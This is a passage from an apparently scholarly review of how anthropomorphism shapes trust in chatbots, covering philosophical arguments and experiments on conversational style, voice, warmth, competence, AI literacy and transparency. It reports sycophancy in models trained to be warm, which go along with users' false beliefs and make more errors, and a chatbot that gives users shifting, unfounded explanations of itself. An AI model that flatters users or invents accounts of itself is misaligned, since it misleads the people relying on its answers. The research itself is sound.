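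Reinecke and colleagues cite an experiment by Andersen and colleagues, who had people search a virtual forest for other beings when there were none. They told some participants that the chance of meeting one was 5% and others that it was 95%. People reported more beings in mist than in clear air, but what they had been told to expect mattered most. Reinecke and colleagues suggest that something similar happened to Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced that the company's model LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine told LaMDA that it would presumably like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true.

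Another of their examples is closer to chatbots because it involves conversation. Experimenters let infants of about a year old watch an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped back. When the box then swivelled to one side, the infants looked in that direction, as they would with a person but not with an ordinary inanimate object.

The habit of inferring a mind from conversation may not need an evolutionary explanation. Descartes thought that the ability to use words appropriately in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and until recently this sign was dependable, because only people could keep up a varied conversation. A lifetime of such conversations could produce the habit. When it leads people to see a mind where there is none, Freire and colleagues call it "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Research reviewed in *The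 Embodied Hijack* found that people attribute beliefs and goals to systems even while acknowledging that the systems have none.

People can detect an agent without believing what it says. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, describe a step between the two. They argue that people in conversation also assign each other social roles, such as teacher or doctor, and can assign a role to someone who lacks the abilities it requires. Their example is a popular entomology teacher who has to teach music history. He plays the clarinet and has read a few books over the summer, and he passes for an expert by acting confident and giving vague but credible replies. A user may similarly come to treat a chatbot as her doctor because it talks like one.

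### Competence and feeling

Heersmink and colleagues say that the more people anthropomorphise chatbots, the more they tend to trust them. They list emotions, beliefs, reasoning and consciousness together, though not every human quality that people attribute to a chatbot gives them a reason to trust it. Believing that a chatbot is good at geography, unlike believing that it is lonely, gives someone a reason to take its advice about geography.

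Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, examined separately how attributing intelligence and attributing feelings to ChatGPT relate to trust in it. They had 410 American adults judge which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then showed them advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, and let them change their answers. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time. On scales from 1 to 100, people gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for intelligence, which included abilities such as reasoning and memory, and 12 for feelings such as happiness and fear. People who gave it higher scores for intelligence took its advice more often, while those who gave it higher scores for feelings took it slightly less often. People who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general,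 but they did not follow its advice more.

This counts against the simple claim that more anthropomorphism means more trust, at least for factual questions. Attributing feelings to a chatbot might matter more in a conversation about a divorce. The link between seeing ChatGPT as intelligent and following its advice doesn't support Heersmink and colleagues' argument much either. The study measured attitudes without changing them, so it can't establish that seeing ChatGPT as intelligent caused anyone to follow it. And a person who believes from experience that ChatGPT is good with facts has a sensible reason to take its advice on populations, without believing it has a mind.

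### Whether users take the output for testimony

In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2026) argues that people ordinarily treat chatbots as informants. He borrows a distinction between an informant, whose word a person can accept or challenge, and a mere source, such as a thermometer. He observes that people argue with chatbots, as they would not with a thermometer, treat "You're right, I was mistaken" as a real retraction, and get annoyed by evasive answers. He admits that these observations are not formal social science.

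The usual practices of conversation may also mislead chatbot users. Magnus and colleagues report an exchange from November 2024 in which a user asked a chatbot running on Meta's Llama why it couldn't give links to its sources. It cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse the sources. When the user pressed, it withdrew this explanation, said that its training data contained no web addresses, and apologised. A person's retraction would have been informative, but the user had no more reason to believe the chatbot's second explanation than its first.

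But people can talk to something as if it were a person without believing that it is one. The philosopher Fintan Mallory thinks chatbot users are engaged in make-believe. Magnus and colleagues compare this to the way people talk about constellations. Someone who tells a friend to find Orion's belt and look up from there doesn't believe there is a hunter in the sky. The pretence is a convenient way to talk about real stars. Similarly, a user may read an answer as if someone had asserted it, then decide whether to believe it. If challenged, she would readily admit that nobody had asserted it. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, allows for attitudes ranging from such pretence to outright delusion, so a remark like "it understands me" is weak evidence of what the speaker believes.

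A user can pretend that a chatbot is a speaker and still believe its answers. The friend who follows the directions from Orion's belt finds a real star, and a user who is only playing along may really come to believe that the Mona Lisa dates from 1815. So the argument doesn't require that users mistake a chatbot for a person, only that they judge its answers by habits suited to people.

Trust in chatbots may instead come from a general habit of believing computers. Magnus believes an online shop when its website lists a product as out of stock, although no person has told him so. People also believe departure boards and calculators. If the same habit explains their trust in chatbots, they might trust a more machine-like chatbot just as much. Philosophers can't settle this by argument alone, because it depends on whether people's trust changes when a chatbot gives the same answers in a different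 manner.

### Which human-like descriptions are accurate

Heersmink and colleagues treat chatbots as instruments whose output is statistical computation. Not everyone accepts that this rules out assertion. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne set out the thesis that some chatbot output is genuine assertion. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan regrets that readers took one of his earlier papers to mean that chatbots are *just* next-token predictors and therefore cannot have beliefs.

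Magnus argues that a chatbot has a model of what people write but none of the world, so its sentences can only be "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that they come from a process indifferent to truth. An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues is evidence against this. They trained a small model only on records of moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered this representation, the model's moves changed. Magnus replies that a chatbot has also learned from gossip about the game and essays on Shakespeare's *Othello*, any of which may cause it to make mistakes. That is a reason to expect errors, but it doesn't show that the model represents only words. Developers also now train chatbots on tasks whose answers software can check, as the makers of Apertus 1.5 did, so the training rewards correct answers as well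 as likely ones.

The fairest approach is to judge chatbots on one human quality at a time, as Freire and colleagues do. In a 2020 survey, only about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious. Whether chatbots have knowledge is more contested. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that they increasingly meet standards of knowledge based on reliability, but not those that require a knower to have reasons.

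For practical purposes, then, "it knows a lot about tax" can be a fair description of a chatbot. People go wrong when they also assume, as they normally would of a human adviser, that it will notice when a question is beyond it and has something to lose if it bluffs. A user who assumes this may be right about the chatbot's competence and still trust it on questions it can't answer reliably.

### Less human-like design and more friction

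Heersmink and colleagues recommend that developers stop designing chatbots that confuse users about what chatbots are. They think reminders such as "as an AI model" are unlikely to be enough while the chatbot still uses "I" and emojis. They also want developers to make the exchange less smooth by pointing users to sources whenever the chatbot presents something as true and by displaying its confidence level. This reverses a common design ideal, expressed by the design theorist Donald Norman, that a tool should feel like a natural extension of the person.

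They admit that the remedy has a drawback: frequent reminders of a chatbot's limits will make it harder for users to hold a conversation, which is part of what a chatbot is for. They leave it to developers to find the balance.

In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) think critics of human-like design overlook other harms. Some people, including many neurodivergent users, think and express themselves better in long, personal exchanges with a chatbot, and often know perfectly well what they are talking to. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that institutions that treat this as confusion have not earned the authority to do so. This is a good objection to assuming that users are deluded, but a weaker one to worries about factual errors, because someone can know exactly what a chatbot is and still believe it when it gives the wrong dose of a painkiller.

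A plainer manner may also lower trust without calibrating it. If a colder tone only makes a user doubt answers at random, most of the ones she rejects will be correct, because most of the answers are correct. Like a uniformly fluent style, a warning under every answer doesn't help her tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

Reinecke and colleagues propose training users instead. A teacher might show a class a chatbot's analysis of *Hamlet*, most of it sound, and then reveal that one of the scenes it discusses does not exist. The method comes from research on misinformation, where showing people a few falsehoods and identifying them as false has made people harder to mislead. Reinecke and colleagues had no test of it with chatbots.

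Friction has fewer drawbacks if developers add it only to the kinds of questions a chatbot often gets wrong. In the tenants' example, a prompt to check the answer could appear only on questions about local rules, which made up a tenth of all questions but accounted for most of the errors.

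## Experiments on human-like design

Experimenters can test whether a human-like manner makes people trust a chatbot by changing the manner and keeping the answers the same. Several teams have done roughly this since 2024, but their results conflict, and they measured different things. Some asked people how much they trusted the system (stated trust), some asked how accurate or credible its answers seemed (perceived accuracy), and some recorded behavior, such as whether people handed over money or agreed with a wrong answer.

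### Conversation, voice and the word "I"

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, and randomly assigned each person a highly conversational version or a plainer one. Each person chose a question from a prepared list, received a false answer and rated how credible the assistant was. Some answers were absurd, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People trusted the conversational version more.

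Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", the rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The conversational manner made people less likely to apply it. In an earlier conference version of the paper, they instead argued that the manner strengthened social presence, roughly the feeling that someone is there. This is closer to the argument of Heersmink and colleagues that users treat a chatbot's answers as a person's testimony. Both explanations may be right, but they come from the same 477 people, so the effect is better established than the reason for it.

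Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational manner would also raise trust in true answers. It might raise trust in both equally. Suppose people then accepted five more answers in every hundred, right or wrong, from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. Out of 2,000 answers, they would accept 95 more right ones and five more wrong ones. They would be better off on balance unless a wrong answer did more than 19 times as much harm as a right one did good, which could easily be the case with advice about cancer.

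The second part of the experiment tested ways to make people more sceptical. Some participants couldn't check the answer, and some saw only a small icon warning that it might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some had to click it before continuing, and the rest could ignore it. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked it.

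People who click an optional button may already have doubts, which would make the button look more effective than it is. The compulsory button is a better test, because the researchers decided who had to click it. Both buttons gave people more information about a particular answer, which they sensibly used, but neither made them better judges of health advice.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) tested two narrower cues on 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90. A simulated chatbot gave its answers in text alone or in both text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". People who heard the voice found the chatbot more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. Using "I" raised perceived accuracy and lowered perceived risk in only one context.

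A voice doesn't make information more accurate, so the higher ratings were unwarranted. But people may not have given them because the chatbot seemed human. People who both read and hear an answer receive it twice, and may mistake the extra ease of taking it in for accuracy. Testing a silent chatbot that displayed each answer twice would help separate the two explanations.

In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used the same two cues to compare 1,530 Americans from four generations. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, found the chatbot less human-like and less competent than older people did, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. But the voice raised perceived accuracy in every generation, and young adults were no less susceptible to it. Using "I" had no general effect. People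 aged 58 to 78 would be more likely to check information about medication and illness elsewhere, while the youngest group would be more likely to check information about cooking.

The two samples may overlap. Three researchers worked on both studies, the cues were identical, and the second sample's age range, 18 to 78, lies within the first's. It is therefore safer to treat the 2026 paper as a closer look at the same effect than as an independent replication. Combining the samples might also count some people twice.

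The weak results for "I" in these experiments suggest that removing the word wouldn't help much, although critics of human-like design, including Heersmink and colleagues, often object to it.

### More human-like but no more trusted

The largest of these experiments found no general effect on trust. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Everyone chatted in their own language for four or five minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about everyday subjects such as food. They all knew it was an AI.

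The researchers varied two sets of cues. In the human-like design, the chatbot had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone and an uneven response speed, while in the plain design it had a robot emoji and replied quickly and neutrally. Separately, they told the model either to be warm, empathetic and curious about the user or to keep to the facts. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people rated the version with both sets of human-like cues 0.39 points higher than the version with neither. Either set alone raised the rating by about 0.2 points.

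To measure trust by behaviour, they used a game with real money. Each player received 100 points and could send any number of them, *x*, to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot then decided how many points, *y*, to return. The player ended up with

100 − *x* + *y*.

Players gained from sending points only if the chatbot returned more than a third of what it received. They knew that its goal was to maximise its own points, so sending any points was a sign of confidence that it would share.

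People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like version as to the plainest. A null result like this is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. An experiment that compares two groups of *n* people has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about

*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*),

where *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. With 600 people in each group, *d* is 0.16. The observed difference was 0.002, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues could rule out a difference as large as 0.2. Even an effect of that size would be modest: about 58% of the people with the human-like chatbot would send more than the average person with the plain one. The human-like chatbot did make people talk more. They sent it more messages, with a *d* of 0.25.

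The human-like cues made GPT-4o seem more like a person but no more competent or intelligent. The researchers suggest that trust stayed the same because perceived competence did not change.

The full set of human-like cues made the chatbot seem clearly more human-like in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Brazilians who got human-like versions said they trusted the AI more, were keener to use it again and were more likely to see it as a potential friend. In Japan, the version with a name and an informal tone but no added warmth lowered all three measures. The researchers wonder whether Japanese users' familiarity with human-like machines makes them quicker to notice when one is inauthentic.

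These differences are weak evidence about national cultures. With about 100 people per version in each country, the formula gives a *d* of 0.40, so the experiment would have missed most small effects. Three human-like versions, six countries and six outcomes also make 108 comparisons, and about five of those would pass the usual test of significance by chance even if no version had any effect anywhere. The Brazilian results point the same way on several outcomes, but those outcomes come from the same 400 people, and someone who likes a chatbot will probably rate it highly on all of them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues themselves call the country results exploratory.

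Three of the four researchers work for Google, which offers its own chatbot and might welcome the main finding. They have published their data and code, so others can check the finding. A larger problem is that the game poorly measures the trust at issue when someone asks a chatbot about a painkiller. A person might expect a program to keep all the money and still believe what it says about medicine. Stated trust, measured partly by asking people whether the chatbot's information was correct, didn't rise significantly overall either. But they had been chatting with it about food and had little reason to doubt anything it said.

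Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied a higher-stakes subject by having 1,256 people, over 90% of them in the United States, ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The eight versions of the adviser combined a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code number, and a friendly style with small talk or a procedural one. The table gives the effect of each cue on perceived human-likeness, on a seven-point scale, averaged over the other two cues.

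| Cue | Human-like version | Machine-like version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.29 |
| Picture | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.20 |
| Name | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.01 |

Writing style had the most effect on how human-like people found the adviser, and the name had almost none. But all eight combinations together accounted for only 1.6% of the variation. The rest came from factors such as how readily each person sees human qualities in machines.

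None of the combinations significantly changed trust in the adviser's competence and reliability (cognitive trust) or in its warmth and goodwill (affective trust). But people who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that design affects trust indirectly, by making the adviser seem human.

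That may be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.18 standard deviations. If the entire 0.39 correlation between human-likeness and cognitive trust were causal, the style would raise that trust by about 0.07 (0.18 × 0.39). With 628 people on each side, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 or more. The null result is therefore compatible with a small indirect effect or with none. The correlation might exist only because people who like a chatbot rate it highly on everything.

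The paper's conclusion about risk also needs care. People who found the adviser more human-like tended to have higher cognitive trust in it, and people with higher cognitive trust tended to see less risk in its recommendation. But overall, people who found the adviser more human-like saw slightly more risk in the recommendation (a correlation of 0.10).

### What people hear about a chatbot beforehand

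Advertisements and news reports also encourage people to see chatbots as human-like or as machines. Experimenters can vary these messages without changing the chatbot itself, so the quality of its answers stays the same.

Inie (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some of which used human-like terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in those terms. Trust seemed to depend more on the type of product in combination with the kind of human quality in the description.

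For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (not the Chen and colleagues of the prime-number dispute) ran an experiment in November 2024 with 470 American adults without computing expertise. Participants watched either no video or one of three videos, each less than five minutes long. The first video presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text. The second presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired.

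The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It also made language models seem more human-like. But people who watched it reported the least trust in language models' output, at 4.31 out of 7, while those who watched the tool video reported the most, at 4.77. The other two groups fell in between. This fits Magnus's observation that people readily believe online shops and other computer systems that nobody would take for a person. Presenting a chatbot as a tool may remind people of useful and dependable software.

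Nine months later, the team tested behaviour by asking 604 people, some of whom had first watched a video, to answer eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were correct, and half contradicted themselves, regardless of whether they were correct. For example, one answer included both the claim that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and the claim that the authorities have banned diving there. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to agree with the self-contradictory answers.

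Chen and colleagues think such a message may help users stay alert. In this experiment, though, half of the self-contradictory answers were correct, so a user who distrusted all of them would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. Rejecting such answers would be more useful with real chatbots if their contradictions usually indicate mistakes. The machine video also explained how models work, so its effect may have come from that knowledge rather than from making the system seem less human.

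### Warmth and competence

A human-like chatbot may seem friendly, capable or both, and these impressions may affect trust differently. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently by instructing Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence. Each participant in one group interacted with all nine combinations twice and rated them on seven-point scales. Another group did the same with two kinds of empathy. In total, 115 people, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, took part in over 2,000 interactions.

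Raising a chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased stated trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.6. Warmth increased human-likeness by 1.3 points, and competence had no significant effect on it. A designer can therefore change how much people trust a chatbot largely independently of how human it seems.

Similarly, the effect of empathy on trust depended on its type. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood the user's state of mind. Expressing the user's feelings as if it shared them made the chatbot seem more human but did not increase trust.

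The strong effect of competence is mostly good news, since people should trust an incoherent chatbot less. But the maximally competent version was only a model instructed to sound capable, and people can trust a chatbot because it sounds competent even when it isn't. Participants also encountered all nine combinations one after another, which made the differences more obvious to them than to someone who uses one chatbot every day and has nothing to compare it with.

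Colombatto and colleagues found a compatible result in a population quiz that let people change their answers after seeing advice. Among people who attributed almost no feelings to ChatGPT, advice-taking was about three percentage points higher for each extra ten points they gave its intelligence. Attributing feelings to ChatGPT went with less advice-taking, but that estimate was much less precise.

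People's stated trust only partly matched their behaviour. Rating ChatGPT as more conscious correlated at 0.25 with stated general trust in it, but at −0.10 with taking its advice. Stated general trust correlated at 0.41 with taking its advice, so it accounted for only about 17% of the differences between people in advice-taking. An experimenter using only the questionnaire could have concluded that seeing ChatGPT as conscious makes people rely on it.

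Participants switched in 58% of the cases where the advice contradicted their first answer. Their accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% before the advice to 63.1% after, because the advice was no better than their own guesses. People who happened to get more accurate advice did not follow it significantly more often. Participants had little chance to learn how accurate the advice was, so this result is better evidence about the difficulty of calibrating trust without feedback than about seeing minds in machines.

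### Warmer models make more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the assumption that a developer can change a chatbot's manner without affecting its accuracy. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations so that they sounded warmer but kept the same meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four smaller open-weight models on the rewritten replies and compared each model with its original version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions.

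The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The overall average increase was 7.4 points, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30. The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test, so even the average increase is substantial.

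The gap widened when users expressed sadness, with the warm models making 11.9 points more errors than the originals. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. The gap also widened, to 11 points, when users stated a false belief, for example by suggesting London when asking for the capital of France. Researchers call the tendency to go along with users' mistaken opinions sycophancy.

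Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but this explained little of the gap. GPT-4o may have sometimes softened facts when it rewrote the replies, in which case the models would have learned inaccuracy from the content as well as the tone. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewritten messages against the originals, which is reassuring but would not reveal rare changes.

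The researchers suggest two possible reasons for the effect. People often soften the truth to be kind, and a model that learns to be kind may also learn to do this. The other possibility is that earlier training rewarded models for pleasing the people who rated their answers. Neither reason makes the trade-off inevitable. A good therapist can disagree with a client warmly, and a developer could train a model on examples of that. Companies may also train their models more carefully than the researchers did, so the models of late 2026 may not show increases of the same size.

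The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. The researchers point out that OpenAI reversed a change to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. A company that builds a companion app on someone else's model may never retrain it, but can tell it in the system prompt to be warm. In the experiment, such instructions also increased errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than with retraining.

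On standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest one, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Companies like to publish capability scores of this kind. A company could therefore make its chatbot warmer and less reliable but publish almost the same results as before, and a buyer could easily miss the loss of reliability.

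Ibrahim and colleagues tested only models, so they can't tell how many of the extra errors people would believe. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) partly addresses this question with a study of people who looked up information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. Warmth made people more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on the person, with some users always checking and others never doing so. Those who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, even though two chatbots may make the same mistake.

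The effects of warmth on a model's accuracy and on users' trust multiply, because the number of wrong answers people accept is the number of wrong answers times the share they accept. Suppose a plain chatbot gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and a user accepts half of those answers, or 100. If warmth training adds 74 errors, she accepts 137. If the warmer manner also raises the share she accepts from 50% to 55%, she accepts 151. The 55% figure is invented, but even a small effect on trust matters more when the same design also lowers accuracy.

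### Why the results conflict

The experiments that changed a chatbot's manner or its description compare as follows:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Did trust rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Sundar | conversational style | perceived credibility of false advice | yes |
| Cohn and colleagues, 2024 | voice, "I" | perceived accuracy | yes for voice, in one context for "I" |
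| Yazan and colleagues | warmth | agreement with wrong answers | yes |
| Kadambi and colleagues | warmth, competence | stated trust | yes, mostly through competence |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | name, emoji, tone, warmth | money sent, stated trust | not overall |
| Reani and colleagues | photograph, name, style | stated trust | no |
| Inie | product description | stated trust | no |
| Chen and colleagues | video about language models | stated trust | highest after the tool video |

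Whether an experiment measured what people said or what they did doesn't explain the differing results in the table. The clearest null result comes from a game with real money, but Yazan and colleagues found an effect on behaviour, while Reani and colleagues and Inie found none on stated trust. Nationality can't be the whole explanation either, because nearly all the participants in both the voice experiment and the financial one were American. High stakes might make people more attentive to manner, but the stakes were high in the financial experiment too.

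The choice of cue explains more, since names and pronouns did almost nothing, while voice and warmth had effects in at least some experiments. People may be responding to the conversation as a whole rather than to labels attached to it. In a separate survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and 22% mentioned how quickly the chatbot responded, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Yet 75% rated the same chatbot as conscious when asked directly, so some of the high ratings for human qualities in these studies may come from asking about those qualities directly.

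The effect of added warmth may also depend on how warm the chatbot already is. Kadambi and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from moving from minimal to medium warmth. Maximal warmth added less than a tenth of a point of trust, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o is friendly by default, so even the plain version in the six-country experiment may have been warm enough that more warmth made no difference. If Liao and Sundar compared their conversational assistant with a colder one, they had more room to find an effect. This explanation fits the numbers, but testing it would require giving the same people's questions to chatbots at several levels of warmth.

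It may also matter whether people had anything to judge. A user who chats about food has no answer to accept or reject. Someone who reads that ginger is better than chemotherapy has a strong reason to doubt it, and a friendly manner might weaken that doubt. The financial experiment falls in between, because most people can't tell whether an investment recommendation is good. To test this, researchers could give people the same true and false answers in a plain and a human-like manner, and count how many of each they accept. They would also learn whether the human-like manner makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or only more willing to agree.

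Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but many people have used the same chatbot for years. Trust might grow with familiarity, or fall as users discover mistakes. Heersmink and colleagues consider fluency a large part of the problem, but even the plainest chatbot in the six-country experiment replied in fluent sentences and responded to what the user had said, so the results can't show how much trust those abilities produce on their own. Comparing a chatbot with a page of search results containing the same information would test this better.

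## Experiments on users' knowledge and experience

If people trust chatbots too much because they know too little about them, people who know more about AI should be more careful, and so should people who have used a chatbot long enough to catch its mistakes. Researchers have tested both predictions, though seldom by telling people anything about a particular chatbot's training data.

### Knowing less and wanting AI more

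Seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite. When Tully, Longoni and Appel asked four groups, about two thirds to three quarters of each predicted that people who know more would be keener. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at knowledgeable customers.

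Tully and colleagues usually measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions about how AI works and where companies use it. In one study, 234 undergraduates rated how they would use a text generator for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer on the test was associated with reported use 0.05 points lower. In another study, a representative US sample of 1,006 people said whether they would rather have a human or an AI do tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. Each extra correct answer was associated with a preference for AI that was 0.10 points weaker on a seven-point scale. People in countries with more AI expertise were also less enthusiastic about AI, even after adjusting for income, education and life expectancy.

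The researchers attribute this to AI seeming magical to people who don't know how it works. A program that can tell which jokes are funny seems to need a sense of humour, unless one knows that it can do this by matching patterns. People with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and reported more awe. In a study of 1,000 people, they rated AI as less capable and feared it more, and in a follow-up to another study they considered it less ethical. They were attracted to AI despite these opinions.

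The last study was the best test of this explanation. Some people considered tasks that seem to call for human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, while others considered related tasks that don't, such as checking the facts and sources of a news story. Less knowledgeable people were more willing than more knowledgeable people to give an AI the first kind of task, but less willing to give it the second.

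Receptivity, which Tully and colleagues define as a leaning towards using AI, differs from trust in its answers. In the undergraduate study, a student who would let the program write her essay and then check every fact scored 4 out of 5, while one who would only borrow its ideas scored 2. The first student wants to save effort and may not believe the draft. Asking a chatbot about the maximum dose of a painkiller is also more like checking facts than writing an editorial, so if the reversal in the last study applies to such questions, people who know little about AI may be warier than others of its factual answers. The study in which people judged countries' populations also suggests this, because those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, and people who know less about AI tend to think it less capable.

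The strength of the link also varies widely. Test scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in receptivity in the representative American sample, but for only about 0.5% when people answered general questions about AI products. Tully and colleagues measured knowledge without changing it, so they can't say whether a course on AI would make anyone more cautious. The experiments on human-like design came closer to a causal test with the short video that explained how language models work. The video made people less likely to accept self-contradictory answers, half of which were correct.

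These experiments don't address secrecy, because a computer scientist could answer every question on the test correctly and still know nothing about what went into GPT-6 Astra.

### What happens when people learn more about a system

Two studies from before ChatGPT gave people information about a particular system. They used simpler kinds of AI and are now mainly of historical interest, but they exposed a problem that newer work hasn't solved.

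Ashoori and Weisz (2019), in *In AI We Trust?*, had 320 people rate written descriptions of an AI that helped to set prison sentences or plan meals. Some descriptions stated that information would be available about the source and amount of the training data and the model's accuracy in tests, while others stated that it would not. Promising this information raised the average trustworthiness rating from 2.0 to 2.4 on a four-point scale. One participant who got no information about training wrote, "It makes me think they are hiding something." A model that people could examine to see why it had made a decision scored 2.4, compared with 2.1 for a black box.

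People trusted the system less when they noticed its opacity, which counts against any simple claim that black boxes attract trust. But the participants who trusted the system more had no better grounds to, because they never saw the information. They learned only that someone would publish an accuracy figure, which could have been 95% or 55%.

The measure of trustworthiness also had a flaw. One of its four statements was that the decision maker needed more information about how the model was trained and tested, and agreeing with it lowered the score. A description that promised this information was therefore bound to score higher. The flaw can't explain the whole effect, because ratings of the system's technical competence, which didn't include that statement, also rose by 0.4 points.

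The higher ratings are partly defensible, because a company with good test results has more reason to publish them than a company with bad ones. Willingness to publish is therefore some evidence of quality. But it is weak evidence if companies can earn the same credit with a vague summary, as several of the early Californian filings suggest they might.

Kartikeya (2021), in *Examining Correlation Between Trust and Transparency with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured behaviour instead. Fifty people read 15 restaurant reviews and guessed how many stars each reviewer had given. They then saw a model's guess and could change their own. Half saw only the guess, and the other half also saw the model's confidence and the words that had influenced its guess most. The table gives the percentage of answers that moved towards the model's, excluding cases where the person already agreed with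 it.

| Model's guess | Guess only | Guess with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33% | 60% |
| Wrong by one or two stars | 33% | 56% |
| Badly wrong | 50% | 65% |

The explanations increased the model's influence by 26 percentage points when it was right and by 15 even when it was badly wrong. So they would do more good than harm unless users saw badly wrong guesses more than about 1.7 times as often as correct ones. These figures are rough, because each group had only 25 people. People who saw the explanations did not report more trust in the final questionnaire, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect.

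A later experiment found no benefit or harm from opacity, but it measured a different outcome, willingness to share personal data. In *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025) told 240 people about a fictitious sleep app that would have their data analysed by a human expert, a "white-box" AI with readable rules, or a "black-box" neural network. On 7-point scales, participants rated the white box more transparent than the black box (5.2 versus 3.9) but were about equally willing to share data with either (5.8 and 6.0). With roughly 80 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, and average willingness was near the top of the scale. Willingness to share sleep data with an app is also quite different from willingness to believe its advice.

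In other experiments, disclosure has lowered people's trust in chatbots but left their behaviour much the same. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people saw one of three warning labels, or none, on a chatbot that flattered its users. The two stronger labels reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. The third label, which only identified it as an AI, had no measurable effect. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that sets the claims in a chatbot's answers about research beside the evidence for them. The 26 people who tried it trusted the language model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they didn't rely on the model significantly less, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest change.

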